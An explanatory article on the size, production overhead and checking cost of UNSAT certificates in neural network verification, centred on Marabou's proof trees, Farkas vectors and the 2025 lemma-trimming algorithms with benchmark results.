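# Size and checking cost of certificates for neural network verification

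## What a certificate contains and how its cost is measured

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a neural network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a given range. The oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, is a family of small networks that advise an aircraft on how to avoid a collision. Each network takes five measurements, including the distance to the other aircraft and the relative speeds, and picks one of five advisories. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes one property the engineers wanted: if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network will not advise "clear of conflict". Testing can cover only some of the inputs in that range. A verifier is a program that decides whether the property holds for the whole range, and a certificate (or proof) is a record of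 its reasoning that a smaller program, the checker, can check independently.

Certificates take time and memory to produce, but people use them because verifiers make mistakes. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, report that verification tools have more than 20,000 lines of code, and most of these tools use floating-point arithmetic, which introduces rounding errors. When Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained networks with violations deliberately hidden in the input range, three established verifiers (α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou) reported some of the false properties as proven. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT made errors on the same networks because both relied on the same buggy library, so agreement between them would have been poor evidence that a result was correct.

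### Queries and their two answers

A verifier searches for an input that violates a property. Its query consists of a network, an input range and the negation of the property. For the aircraft, the verifier searches for a situation in which the intruder is ahead and approaching but the network advises "clear of conflict". It answers SAT (satisfiable) if such an input exists and UNSAT (unsatisfiable) if none does, so the user hopes for UNSAT.

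The certificate for a SAT answer is the counterexample itself, an input that anyone can check by running the network on it and looking at the output. The annual competition for verifiers relies on this check. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) gives the scoring rules, under which a tool gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one. If tools disagree, the organisers accept the reported violation if and only if its counterexample is valid. The rules require no comparable evidence for an UNSAT answer, so a wrong one is penalised only if another tool finds the violation.

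An UNSAT answer is a statement about infinitely many inputs, so no single input can establish it. Complexity theory gives some reason to expect that some UNSAT answers need large certificates. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) points out that deciding a query is NP-complete even for networks with only ReLU neurons and simple bounds on inputs and outputs. Problems in NP have short witnesses for their yes answers, and the witness here is the violating input. If every UNSAT query also had a certificate whose size grew only polynomially with the query, NP would equal coNP, the class of problems whose no answers have short witnesses. Whether the two classes are equal is a major open problem. This argument concerns the worst case, so the size of certificates for the queries people actually ask is an empirical question.

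### Linear constraints and the Farkas lemma

Most neurons in these networks apply the function ReLU(x) = max(x, 0). If its input is positive, a neuron is active and passes the input on unchanged. Otherwise, it is inactive and outputs zero. Everything else in the network is linear arithmetic, and contradictions between linear constraints have compact certificates.

Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, show how this works on a toy network with two inputs, three ReLU neurons and one output. Write x1 and x2 for the inputs, y for the output, and b and f for what goes into and comes out of each neuron. The network then amounts to four equations:

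- x1 − x2 − b1 = 0
- 2·f1 + b2 = 0
- f1 − b3 = 0
- f2 + 2·f3 − y = 0

Three more equations, of the form f − b − a = 0, define a variable a for each neuron, equal to its output f minus its input b, which is never negative. The query is whether the output y can be at most −1 when both inputs are between 1 and 2. A person can easily see that the answer is UNSAT, because y = f2 + 2·f3 and ReLU outputs are never negative, but a checker needs this argument written as arithmetic.

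The variables form a vector V, the coefficients of the seven equations form a matrix A, and the variables' lower and upper bounds form vectors l and u. The linear part of the query is A·V = 0 with l ≤ V ≤ u, and the ReLU constraints are listed separately. Multiplying each equation by a chosen number and adding the results gives w·A·V = 0, where w is the vector of multipliers. This new equation must hold for any V that solves the original ones. The largest possible value of its left side is easy to compute, because it occurs when every variable with a positive coefficient in the new equation is at its upper bound and every variable with a negative one is at its lower bound. If that value is below zero, the left side can never equal zero, so the constraints contradict each other.

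The Farkas lemma, in the form that Isac and colleagues use, gives the converse, that some such w exists whenever constraints of this shape have no solution. So any purely linear contradiction has a certificate, called a Farkas vector or proof vector, with one number per equation. A linear programming solver can construct this vector while it runs.

For the toy network the vector is w = [0 0 −1 −2 0 0 0]. It takes the equation f1 − b3 = 0 times −1 and the equation f2 + 2·f3 − y = 0 times −2, which gives

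−f1 + b3 − 2·f2 − 4·f3 + 2·y = 0.

The three ReLU outputs are at least 0, and y is at most −1. Suppose also that b3 ≤ 0, meaning that neuron 3 is inactive (the text below explains where this bound comes from). Then the left side is at most 0 + 0 − 0 − 0 − 2 = −2, so it cannot be zero. The checker only has to multiply, add and check a sign.

Other vectors would also work. Multiplying the last of the four equations by −1 gives −f2 − 2·f3 + y = 0, whose left side is at most −1, and this version does not use b3. The size of a certificate therefore depends on the steps the verifier took as well as on the query.

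All of these equations are over the real numbers, but a deployed network rounds at every step. A certificate of this kind therefore does not rule out counterexamples caused by rounding. Cordeiro and colleagues cite work that found such floating-point counterexamples to properties that verifiers had established for the real-valued network.

### Case splits and the proof tree

Farkas vectors deal with linear constraints, and a ReLU is linear only once its phase, active or inactive, is fixed. Verifiers in this family therefore start by ignoring the ReLUs and running a linear-programming solver on the linear part of the query. If that part has no solution, the query is UNSAT. If the solver finds a solution that also satisfies every ReLU, the query is SAT. Otherwise, the verifier makes a case split on one neuron. This creates two subqueries, one with the bounds b ≥ 0 and a ≤ 0 (active) and the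 other with b ≤ 0 and f ≤ 0 (inactive), and the verifier repeats the process on each.

The splits form a tree, and the query is UNSAT if every leaf is impossible. The certificate copies this tree and attaches a contradiction to each leaf. In their 2022 paper Isac and colleagues work through a smaller network that needs two splits. Its equations are b1 = x1 − x2, b2 = −2·f1 and y = f2, with x1 between 2 and 3, x2 between −1 and 1, and y between 0.25 and 0.5. The proof tree has three leaves:

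- Neuron 1 is inactive, so b1 ≤ 0. But x1 − x2 is at least 2 − 1 = 1. The vector [−1 0 0] turns this into the equation −x1 + x2 + b1 = 0, whose left side is at most −1.
- Neuron 1 is active and neuron 2 inactive. Then f2 = 0, while the query demands f2 ≥ 0.25. The leaf needs no vector, only the name of the variable whose bounds clash.
- Both neurons are active, so b2 ≥ 0. The equations now give b2 = −2·x1 + 2·x2, which is at most −2. The vector is [−2 1 0 −2 0].

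In this older encoding, the vectors grow from three entries to five down the tree because each active phase adds an equation f = b. The 2025 encoding avoids this growth by using a gap variable a, so a split changes only bounds and every vector in a certificate has the same length.

To check such a tree, the checker confirms that the root matches the original query and then visits each node. At each split, it checks that the two children are the two phases of a ReLU in the query, and it updates the equations and bounds. At each leaf, it computes the combination and checks that the largest value is negative. None of this involves search or division. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the benefit as a transfer of trust from the verifier to the checker, since it may be feasible to prove a checker correct but is usually infeasible to do so for a verifier.

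A certificate's size and checking time depend mainly on its number of leaves. Splitting on one more neuron can double that number, so a network with n ReLU neurons can need up to 2^n leaves. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 neurons. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that recording the whole proof may take a great deal of memory even for small networks.

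Verifiers keep the tree small by deducing tighter bounds, which can fix a neuron's phase without a split. Some of these deductions use the ReLU constraint. For example, if f = ReLU(b) and the verifier has found that f ≤ 5, then b ≤ 5, but this step cannot be derived by combining linear equations. The certificate must then contain a bound-tightening lemma, which consists of the new bound, the rule that justifies it, and a proof vector for the bound it was deduced from.

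The missing bound b3 ≤ 0 in the toy calculation can come from such a lemma. The verifier uses the last of the four equations to derive f3 ≤ −0.5, and from that b3 ≤ 0. (The example is easy, since f3 ≤ −0.5 already contradicts f3 ≥ 0.) A similar lemma fixes neuron 2 as inactive, because b2 = −2·f1 cannot be positive and so f2 ≤ 0. With both lemmas the verifier makes no split, and the certificate is a single node holding two lemmas and one contradiction. Isac and colleagues later trim this example, but even this version illustrates the problem of measurement, because its size can be counted as one leaf or as three proof vectors.

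### Size, time and lost queries

The literature has no common unit for certificate size. Researchers usually measure the proofs of SAT solvers, which are programs for propositional logic, in bytes. Researchers on neural networks mostly count parts of the proof instead. Isac and colleagues counted leaves in 2022 and proof vectors, including those of both leaves and lemmas, in 2025. Duong and colleagues count "sub-proofs". The draft of *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* equates these with the nodes of the tree, but discusses them as leaves in the next sentence. A binary tree with n leaves has 2n − 1 nodes, so the two readings differ by a factor of almost two.

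The choice of unit can affect a certificate's reported size more than any other factor. Both papers on Marabou's certificates use 45 ACAS Xu networks with four properties each. The 2022 experiments produced about 1.46 million leaves over 113 UNSAT queries, or roughly 13,000 per query. The 2025 paper reports an average of 302,021 proof vectors per UNSAT query before any trimming. This does not necessarily mean that certificates grew twentyfold, because the later count includes lemmas and covers a different subset of the queries and a different version of the verifier.

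A certificate's size in bytes also depends on the length of each vector. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU neurons and five outputs. With two equations per neuron and one per output, as in the toy encoding, a vector has about 605 entries. At eight bytes per entry, 302,021 vectors take up about 1.5 gigabytes. This is a rough estimate, and a format that left out the zeros would need less, but it suggests why memory becomes a problem even on networks this small.

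Some certificates store no vectors at their leaves. The format of Duong and colleagues records only which neurons the verifier split on, so the checker has to solve a linear program at every leaf. The number of sub-proofs is then a poor measure of the remaining work, so the draft also reports, for each problem, the number of neurons whose phase is still undecided.

Production overhead is the extra time or memory a verifier uses to write a certificate. It is usually given as a percentage, whose meaning depends on the baseline. The 5.7 percent average in the 2022 paper comes from comparing Marabou with and without proofs. However, Isac and colleagues switched off several of Marabou's bound-tightening components for the experiments because these could not yet record how they derived their bounds. The figure therefore excludes any speed lost by disabling them. The 7 to 20 percent in the 2025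 paper is the overhead that trimming adds to a verifier that already writes proofs.

Checking time is how long the checker takes to check a finished certificate. It depends on the certificate, the checker and the checker's arithmetic. Marabou's own checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, which is faster than exact arithmetic. The number of vectors predicts checking time only roughly. Isac and colleagues found that checking time did not always change in proportion to size, and they suspect that vectors with many zeros are quicker to check.

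Finally, some queries do not finish within a system's time or memory limits, which vary a lot. Isac and colleagues allowed 5 hours and 16 gigabytes for larger networks, and 2.5 hours and 2 gigabytes for smaller ones. Duong and colleagues allowed a total of 1,000 seconds for solving, writing the certificate and checking it.

Unfinished queries also distort the averages. Without trimming, 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries in the 2025 paper ran out of memory, and the average of 302,021 proof vectors covers only the 82 UNSAT queries that every configuration finished. The queries with the largest certificates are probably missing from this average, so the true average is likely higher.

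## Marabou's first certificates, for aircraft collision avoidance networks

Isac and colleagues modified Marabou to produce certificates for UNSAT answers, and as far as they knew in 2022, it was the first neural network verifier to do so. Marabou solves its linear programs with its own code instead of an outside package, so they could change the solver to record how it reached each conclusion. They tested the modified verifier on the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks. Two papers from 2025 extended the measurements to other networks and to a different checker, but the certificates still use the proof tree, vectors and lemmas of the 2022 design.

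### One vector for each bound

Marabou's solver uses the simplex algorithm, which keeps a table of equations, each giving one variable in terms of others. At every step, the algorithm adds multiples of some equations to others, so every equation it produces is a combination of the original ones. A certificate needs the multipliers of that combination.

The solver can read these multipliers off the table. It first gives each original equation its own extra variable, with coefficient 1. If it later adds twice the first equation to the second, the extra variables from those two equations have coefficients 2 and 1 in the new row, and these are the multipliers. Isac and colleagues prove that this works after any number of steps.

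They also prove that whenever simplex finds the constraints impossible, some variable has a lower bound above its upper bound. A certificate for a contradiction therefore only has to explain two bounds. The difficulty is that the verifier keeps changing the bounds. If a row e of the table says that x_i is the sum of the terms c_j·x_j, the verifier can compute a new upper bound for x_i:

u′(x_i) = (sum of c_j·u′(x_j) where c_j > 0) + (sum of c_j·l′(x_j) where c_j < 0)

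Here l′ and u′ are the current lower and upper bounds. Each new bound may tighten a bound on another variable, and one run can include many thousands of these steps. Storing an explanation for each would take a lot of memory, and many of the bounds play no part in the final contradiction.

Marabou instead keeps exactly two vectors per variable, f_l(x_i) for its current lower bound and f_u(x_i) for its current upper bound. Each vector lists the multipliers that derive the bound directly from the original equations and the *ground bounds*, which at first are the bounds that come with the query or with a case split. All the vectors start at zero. When the verifier tightens an upper bound with the formula above, it updates the vector in the same way:

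f_u(x_i) = (sum of c_j·f_u(x_j) where c_j > 0) + (sum of c_j·f_l(x_j) where c_j < 0) + coef(e)

The last term, coef(e), is the vector of multipliers for row e. The rule for lower bounds is the same with f_u and f_l swapped.

The new vector replaces the old one, so with n variables and m equations, the verifier stores 2n vectors of m entries each. This takes O(n·m) memory however many tightenings occur. An ACAS Xu network has roughly 600 variables and 300 equations before any split, so these vectors would take up about 3 megabytes at eight bytes per entry.

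The two-neuron network whose proof tree has three leaves shows how the updates work. In the leaf where both neurons are active, the equations are b1 = x1 − x2, b2 = −2·f1, y = f2, f1 = b1 and f2 = b2, in that order. The ground bounds include x1 ≥ 2, x2 ≤ 1 and b2 ≥ 0. The verifier tightens three bounds:

- The first equation gives b1 ≥ 2 − 1 = 1. The bounds on x1 and x2 come from the query, so their vectors are zero, and f_l(b1) = [1 0 0 0 0].
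- The fourth equation gives f1 ≥ 1. Adding this equation's multipliers, [0 0 0 1 0], to f_l(b1) gives f_l(f1) = [1 0 0 1 0].
- The second equation gives b2 ≤ −2·1 = −2. The vector f_u(b2) is −2 times f_l(f1), plus [0 1 0 0 0] for the second equation itself, which comes to [−2 1 0 −2 0].

The last bound contradicts b2 ≥ 0. The verifier computes the leaf's proof vector by subtracting the lower bound's vector from the upper bound's. The lower bound is a ground bound with a zero vector, so the result is [−2 1 0 −2 0]. Combining the equations with these multipliers gives −2·x1 + 2·x2 − b2 = 0. Neither b1 nor f1 appears in this equation, so the checker does not need the bounds b1 ≥ 1 and f1 ≥ 1 that the verifier used in its derivation.

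### Lemmas and case splits

These vectors can express only linear steps. A verifier also tightens bounds through the ReLUs, and it stores most of those steps as lemmas. For a neuron with input b and output f, the 2022 version of the proof system supports five rules:

- If f has a positive lower bound, b has the same lower bound.
- If b has a positive lower bound, f has the same lower bound.
- Any upper bound on f is also an upper bound on b.
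- If b has an upper bound of zero or less, f is at most 0.
- If b has a positive upper bound, f has the same upper bound.

The third rule derives b ≤ 5 from f ≤ 5. If the verifier found f ≤ 5 by linear steps, the proof vector in the lemma is the current f_u(f). From then on, b ≤ 5 is a ground bound, and later proof vectors can use it without including its derivation.

This increases memory use. A later proof may depend on the lemma, so the verifier cannot safely delete it without first tracing what uses it, which the 2022 version did not do. In their 2025 paper on trimming, Isac and colleagues attribute the very large size of the certificates to this eager storage of lemmas. The O(n·m) limit applies only to the vectors for the current bounds, not to the number of lemmas and leaves that the certificate has to keep.

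A case split adds two nodes to the tree, one for each phase of the neuron. The verifier treats the bounds that come with each phase as ground bounds and resets their vectors to zero. Each child inherits all the other bounds and vectors from its parent.

The inherited vectors remain valid because a split can only tighten ground bounds. In an example from Isac and colleagues, the vector for a variable y derives the upper bound u(x) − l(z). With u(x) = 4 and l(z) = 1, this gives y ≤ 3. If u(x) later falls to 2, the same vector proves y ≤ 1. This is stronger than the recorded bound, so any step that relied on y ≤ 3 still holds. The verifier therefore does not have to recompute its vectors after each split.

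### What the checker does

The checker first compares the root of the tree with the query. It then goes through the tree depth first, keeping a list of the equations and bounds that hold at the current node. At each inner node, it confirms the case split and updates the list.

For each lemma, the checker confirms both the starting bound and the rule. To check f ≤ 5, it combines the equations using the lemma's vector, rearranges the result to give f in terms of the other variables, and computes the largest value the right-hand side can take. If this is at most 5, the bound holds. The checker then confirms that the rule is one of the five and applies to this neuron, and adds b ≤ 5 to its list of bounds. The checker needs the rules in advance, so if developers give the verifier a new way of tightening bounds through ReLUs, they may have to add a rule to the checker as well.

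At a leaf, the checker applies the proof vector to the equations on its list and checks the sign of the result. If two ground bounds already contradict each other, it only has to compare two numbers.

In practice, the verifier and checker are less separate than described here. According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), which describes the later software, Marabou includes the checker and starts it when a search ends in UNSAT. This is convenient, but a user who wants an independent check would need to run a separate program.

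### Failed leaves and their repair

When Isac and colleagues ran the system on the 180 ACAS Xu queries, the checker rejected 77 of the more than 1.46 million leaves in the certificates. These leaves were spread unevenly over the 113 UNSAT queries:

| Rejected leaves in the certificate | Number of queries |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97 |
| 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 55 | 1 |

In their conference slides, Isac and colleagues summarise this as 99.99 percent of leaves having a correct proof. However, a certificate proves its query only if every leaf passes, and 16 of the 113 certificates, or 14 percent, failed. One query accounts for 55 of the 77 rejected leaves, and Isac and colleagues suspect it has inherent numerical problems, such as equations with very small coefficients. Without that query, the checker rejected about one leaf in 66,000. Even this rate would matter for larger trees. The average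 tree here had about 13,000 leaves, and at the same rate a tree ten times that size would contain two rejected leaves on average.

A rejected leaf can mean that the verifier's answer is wrong, or that the answer is right but rounding errors have spoiled the vector. To find out which, Isac and colleagues passed each of the 77 leaves to cvc5, an SMT solver. SMT solvers decide logical formulas that can include arithmetic, and they typically avoid rounding errors. cvc5 found that all 77 leaves were impossible and took less than 20 seconds on each, so the repairs for the whole experiment took less than 26 minutes.

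This works because a leaf is much easier than the query it came from. The splits above it have already fixed the phases of some neurons, and if the verifier is right, the linear constraints alone are contradictory. SMT solvers do badly on whole networks, so Isac and colleagues suggested in 2022 that a fast verifier could do most of the verification and leave the numerically difficult parts to an SMT solver. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) later reported in *Proof-Driven Clause Learning in Neural Network Verification* that cvc5 did not solve a single ACAS Xu query in two hours.

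The repair weakens the guarantee if cvc5 returns UNSAT without a proof, because the user then has to trust cvc5 on that leaf, and cvc5 is a far larger program than the checker. Isac and colleagues propose using an SMT solver that produces proofs, so that its proof could replace the faulty one in the tree. In the experiment, they report only cvc5's answers.

The numerical problems have persisted in later versions. In 2025, Isac and colleagues found one query in the same ACAS Xu set that either failed its check or ran out of memory, which they considered consistent with the 2022 result. The work on clause learning introduced Picid, a verifier that combines Marabou's methods with a SAT solver, and there was again a single unstable ACAS Xu query. When Picid detects that it cannot construct a valid vector, it marks a gap in the certificate, and the checker confirms the rest.

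The 2022 experiment found no wrong UNSAT answers, so it could not show whether certificates catch them. In later work, on a benchmark of networks for control systems, Isac and colleagues found a query on which Marabou reported a violation while Picid wrongly answered UNSAT. Picid's certificate helped in this case because its holes marked the parts of the search that could have gone wrong. The checker rejected outright the certificates for two other UNSAT answers on this benchmark.

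### How long checking took

Isac and colleagues report that checking took less time than solving "by a factor of 66.5% on average". This could mean that checking took 66.5 percent less time than solving, or 66.5 percent of the time. If a query took an hour to solve, checking would take about 20 minutes or about 40 minutes, respectively. The conference slides give no times. The paper's introduction describes checking as "usually considerably faster" than solving, which fits the first reading better but does not rule out the second.

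The 2025 measurements also favour the first reading. For their paper on trimming, Isac and colleagues ran Marabou without trimming on the same 180 queries. The runs averaged 266 seconds over 82 UNSAT and 39 SAT queries, and checking averaged 66 seconds over the UNSAT ones. They do not give a separate solving time for the UNSAT queries, but if checking had taken 66.5 percent of that time, the UNSAT queries would have averaged only 100 seconds, and the SAT queries would have had to average about 615 seconds to bring the overall average to 266.

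That seems unlikely. When Isac and colleagues timed Marabou separately on SAT and UNSAT ACAS Xu queries, the SAT queries were faster, at 465 seconds against 647. If the same proportion held in the trimming experiments, checking took a little under a quarter of the solving time. This doesn't settle what the 2022 figure means, because the software had changed by then and its solving times included writing the certificate, but it makes one third more plausible than two thirds.

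These ratios apply to Marabou's own floating-point checker. Isac and colleagues found that a checker using exact arithmetic took an average of 566 seconds to check Marabou's ACAS Xu certificates, nearly as long as the 647 seconds for solving.

### What the 5.7 percent leaves out

The average overhead of 5.7 percent for producing certificates in the 2022 experiment excludes any speed lost by switching off the bound-tightening components that could not yet record their steps. Most people would use Marabou with those components on, unlike the baseline that Isac and colleagues call "vanilla" Marabou.

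If switching off the components made Marabou take k times as long, the total time with certificates would be 1.057·k times that of full Marabou. The overhead relative to full Marabou would then be 16 percent for k = 1.1 and 111 percent for k = 2. k could be well above 1, since tighter bounds save case splits and each extra split can double the work below it. But the experiment did not measure k, so the 5.7 percent figure is also compatible with a k close to 1.

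Isac and colleagues made an exception for preprocessing, which simplifies a query before the search begins. It did not support proofs either, but they left it on and started recording the proof only after it had finished. This kept the solver fast, but the certificate covers only the preprocessed query, so an error made during preprocessing could go unnoticed.

The average also leaves out SAT queries, because the 2022 evaluation covers only the 113 queries with UNSAT answers. A verifier does not know the answer in advance, so, as Isac and colleagues point out in the trimming paper, it also builds part of a proof on queries that turn out to be SAT, and that part goes unused. The 2022 evaluation does not report memory use either, although lack of memory stopped many of the untrimmed runs in 2025.

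No later paper on Marabou's certificates has measured their full overhead. Both 2025 papers use a version of Marabou that writes certificates as their baseline, so neither compares against Marabou with certificates off and all its features available. *Marabou 2.0* notes that certificates still work with only a subset of Marabou's features, and a 2026 *Marabou Tutorial* still excludes split-and-conquer, the mode that divides a query among parallel workers. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)* reports that verifiers that write certificates also could not use abstraction, which replaces a network with a simpler one, and proposes a way to add it.

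Picid can write certificates in split-and-conquer mode, so its results give some idea of how much time one of these features saves. Isac and colleagues found that this mode reduced Picid's average solving time on UNSAT ACAS Xu queries from 256 to 147 seconds. The queries took about 74 percent longer without it, a much larger increase than the 5.7 percent from recording. The comparison is only indirect, because Picid searches differently from Marabou and the parallel mode uses more processors.

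Picid also uses the recorded vectors to speed up its own search. When it reaches a contradiction, it uses the proof vector to find the bounds that the contradiction depends on, tracing lemmas back to their own proofs. Some of these bounds come from case splits. Suppose Picid has made ten splits on the way to a leaf, but the contradiction depends only on neuron 3 being active and neuron 8 being inactive. Picid then records that these two phases cannot occur together and can skip every other part of the search that assumes both. SAT solvers use the same technique, called conflict-driven clause learning, and Isac and colleagues had suggested it for neural networks in 2022.

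On the UNSAT ACAS Xu queries, Picid without split-and-conquer took 256 seconds on average, compared with 647 for the version of Marabou that writes certificates. A verifier that uses its proofs in this way could save as much time as it spends recording them, and possibly more. Isac and colleagues did not compare Picid with Marabou running with certificates off and every feature on, so it is unknown whether Picid would also be faster than that configuration.

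## Removing unneeded lemmas from Marabou's certificates

Marabou stores each bound-tightening lemma as soon as it derives it, before it can determine whether any later contradiction will use the new bound. Usually none does. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac et al., 2025) reports that more than four fifths of the vectors in an average certificate were unnecessary on the ACAS Xu networks. The paper gives three algorithms for finding unneeded lemmas and deleting them during the search.

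Lemmas accumulate because, unlike the vectors for linear steps, new ones do not replace old ones. If the upper bound on a neuron's output falls from 5 to 4 and later to 3, each change can add a lemma about the neuron's input, with its own vector. A lemma holds only at the tree node where the verifier learned it and below that node, so the verifier may derive and store the same bound again in another branch.

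Trimming removes only lemmas. Every leaf needs its own proof of impossibility, so the tree keeps its shape and each leaf keeps its vector.

### Tracing contradictions back to lemmas

Dependency analysis, the simplest of the algorithms, starts at a leaf. The leaf's proof vector combines the equations into a sum of terms c_j·x_j. The contradiction uses at most one bound on each variable, upper or lower depending on the sign of c_j. Marabou records which lemma or case split each current bound came from, so one pass through the coefficients identifies the lemmas that the contradiction uses directly.

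Each of those lemmas has its own proof vector. The algorithm analyses these vectors in the same way and continues until it reaches bounds that come from the query or from case splits. The certificate does not need any lemma that the algorithm never reaches from a leaf. Tools for trimming SAT solvers' proofs also work backwards from the conclusion.

The trace has to avoid circular reasoning. A verifier can derive b ≤ 5 from f ≤ 5 for the same neuron, and f ≤ 5 from b ≤ 5, so without a safeguard the algorithm could justify each bound by the other. Isac and colleagues therefore number the lemmas in the order the verifier learned them, and allow a lemma to depend only on those with lower numbers. The algorithm also marks each lemma it has analysed, so that it does not repeat the work when several vectors use the same lemma.

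The toy network with three ReLU neurons shows the effect. Its certificate is a single node with two lemmas, f2 ≤ 0 and b3 ≤ 0, and a contradiction vector that gives

−f1 + b3 − 2·f2 − 4·f3 + 2·y = 0.

The contradiction uses the lower bounds of f1, f2 and f3 and the upper bounds of b3 and y. Of these, only b3 ≤ 0 comes from a lemma. The vector for that lemma gives f3 = 0.5·y − 0.5·f2, which uses the upper bound of y and the lower bound of f2. Both bounds belong to the query, so the trace ends there. The proof never uses the upper bound of f2, so it doesn't need the lemma f2 ≤ 0. Deleting this lemma reduces the certificate from three vectors to two.

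### Giving up lemmas that the proof can spare

Dependency analysis keeps every lemma that a contradiction uses, even if the contradiction would also hold without it. Greedy minimization looks for lemmas of this kind. It first computes Δ, the largest value that the combined left side can take, which has to be negative. The distance from Δ to zero is the slack. Removing a lemma loosens a bound and so raises this maximum. The size of the increase depends on the lemma's contribution, which for an upper bound on x_j is

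c_j·(u(x_j) − u_input(x_j)),

where u_input(x_j) is the upper bound in the original query. Lower bounds work the same way.

In the toy example, Δ is −2. Isac and colleagues give every variable without a stated bound the range from −1 to 1, so the query already contains b3 ≤ 1. The lemma lowers this bound to 0, and its contribution is 1·(0 − 1) = −1. Without the lemma, the left side is at most −2 + 1 = −1, which is still negative. The lemma on b3 is therefore also unneeded, and only the contradiction vector remains.

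If a vector uses several lemmas, the algorithm sorts them by the size of their contributions and removes the smallest first, stopping when the next lemma would push the total removed contribution above the slack. This removes as many lemmas as possible from one vector's list, because if any set of ten lemmas fits within the slack, the ten with the smallest contributions must fit too.

The calculation assumes that the bound returns to its value in the original query. A case split or a remaining lemma may supply a tighter bound, so the actual loss can be smaller than the estimate but never larger.

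However, the published algorithm has a small error. It removes a lemma if the total contribution is less than or equal to the slack, but at a leaf the total must be strictly less. Suppose the query had contained b3 ≤ 2 instead of b3 ≤ 1. The lemma's contribution would be −2, equal to Δ, and the algorithm would remove it. The left side could then reach 0, for example with b3 = 2, y = −1 and the other variables at 0, so the vector would no longer prove anything. A correct checker would reject the leaf, so the error could invalidate a certificate but could not make a false one pass.

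Equality is fine for the vectors inside lemmas, because they prove a bound rather than a contradiction. Their slack is the difference between the bound the lemma needs and the bound the vector proves. These can differ because ground bounds keep tightening. In the earlier example, Marabou recorded a vector for y ≤ 3 that later proved y ≤ 1, so a lemma relying on y ≤ 3 would have a slack of 2.

Using up the slack also leaves less room for rounding errors. A leaf whose maximum is −2 can tolerate a larger error than one whose maximum is just below zero. Isac and colleagues do not measure how close their trimmed leaves come to zero. The only ACAS Xu query for which they report a failed check was already unstable in 2022, so there is no sign that the reduced slack caused problems with Marabou's floating-point checker.

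### Why the smallest lists do not give the smallest certificate

Greedy minimization finds the shortest list of lemmas for each vector separately, but the whole certificate can still be larger than necessary, partly because vectors share lemmas. Isac and colleagues give an example in which a vector has a slack of 1 and uses two lemmas with contributions of 0.5 and 0.6. The greedy algorithm drops the first and then has to keep the second, because the two together exceed the slack. But if another vector also uses the first lemma, that lemma stays in the certificate anyway, and it would have been better to drop the second.

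All the minimization experiments include a partial remedy, which is to consider removing only lemmas that no other vector uses yet. The result still depends on the order in which the verifier reaches the leaves, because a lemma removed at the first leaf may be necessary at the next.

Lemmas also differ in how many other lemmas they rely on. Suppose a vector has a slack of 1 and uses three lemmas. One contributes 0.9 and relies on fifty further lemmas, while the other two contribute 0.4 each and rely on none. The greedy algorithm drops the two smaller ones, which leaves fifty-one lemmas. Dropping the largest instead would leave two, provided nothing else used the fifty it relies on.

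The global variant addresses this problem by first trying to remove the candidates that depend on the most lemmas, directly or indirectly. If a candidate does not fit within the slack, the algorithm skips it and tries the next, repeating until it can remove no more. No single lemma in the resulting list is removable, but a different choice might have produced a shorter list. The variant also spends time analysing lemmas that it may then discard.

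All three algorithms keep the proof vectors fixed. Isac and colleagues suggest changing the vectors as future work. This could help in cases like the toy network, where dependency analysis alone would have removed both lemmas with the other contradiction vector, which does not involve b3.

### Deleting lemmas during the search

Isac and colleagues run the analysis each time Marabou proves a leaf impossible, and mark the lemmas that the leaf needs. Once Marabou has explored everything below a node, no future leaf can use the lemmas learned at that node, so Marabou deletes the unmarked ones. Trimming the certificate only after it is finished would also make it quicker to check, but wouldn't keep the verifier from running out of memory before then.

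The verifier keeps lemmas near the root of the tree for most of the run, even if they turn out not to be useful, but it can soon delete those deep in the tree. Peak memory therefore depends on the lemmas along the current path as well as those in the final certificate. Deletion can also save memory on SAT queries, whose partial proofs go unused.

### Results on six benchmarks

The experiments used six sets of queries. Besides the 180 ACAS Xu queries, they were:

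- **CERSYVE:** 12 queries on networks that serve as safety certificates for control systems, with 65 to 198 ReLU neurons each.
- **CORA:** 189 queries on whether small changes to an image of a digit can change how a network with seven layers of 250 neurons classifies it.
- **MaxLeaky:** 177 similar queries on a network that classifies wines. This network was new, and Isac and colleagues trained it to test other activation functions alongside ReLU.
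- **Robotics:** 2,340 queries on robot navigation networks with two hidden layers of 16 neurons.
- **SafeNLP:** 1,080 queries on text classifiers with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons.

The table compares Marabou without trimming (the baseline) to Marabou with greedy minimization, which includes dependency analysis. All figures are averages per query. Verification time covers SAT and UNSAT queries, while the other two measures cover only UNSAT queries.

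| Benchmark | Proof vectors, baseline | Proof vectors, greedy | Verification, baseline (s) | Verification, greedy (s) | Checking, baseline (s) | Checking, greedy (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 52,890 | 266.0 | 294.6 | 66.4 | 7.8 |
| CERSYVE | 163,592 | 51,284 | 87.0 | 93.0 | 13.8 | 2.6 |
| CORA | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,277.9 | 1,583.0 | 1,633.5 | 266.2 |
| MaxLeaky | 55,343 | 34,853 | 60.9 | 59.7 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
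| Robotics | 25,550 | 8,017 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| SafeNLP | 55,067 | 10,119 | 14.7 | 14.9 | 5.9 | 1.0 |

The number of vectors fell by between 37 percent on MaxLeaky and 82 percent on ACAS Xu, CORA and SafeNLP. By the earlier rough estimate, the average ACAS Xu certificate would shrink from about 1.5 gigabytes to about 260 megabytes.

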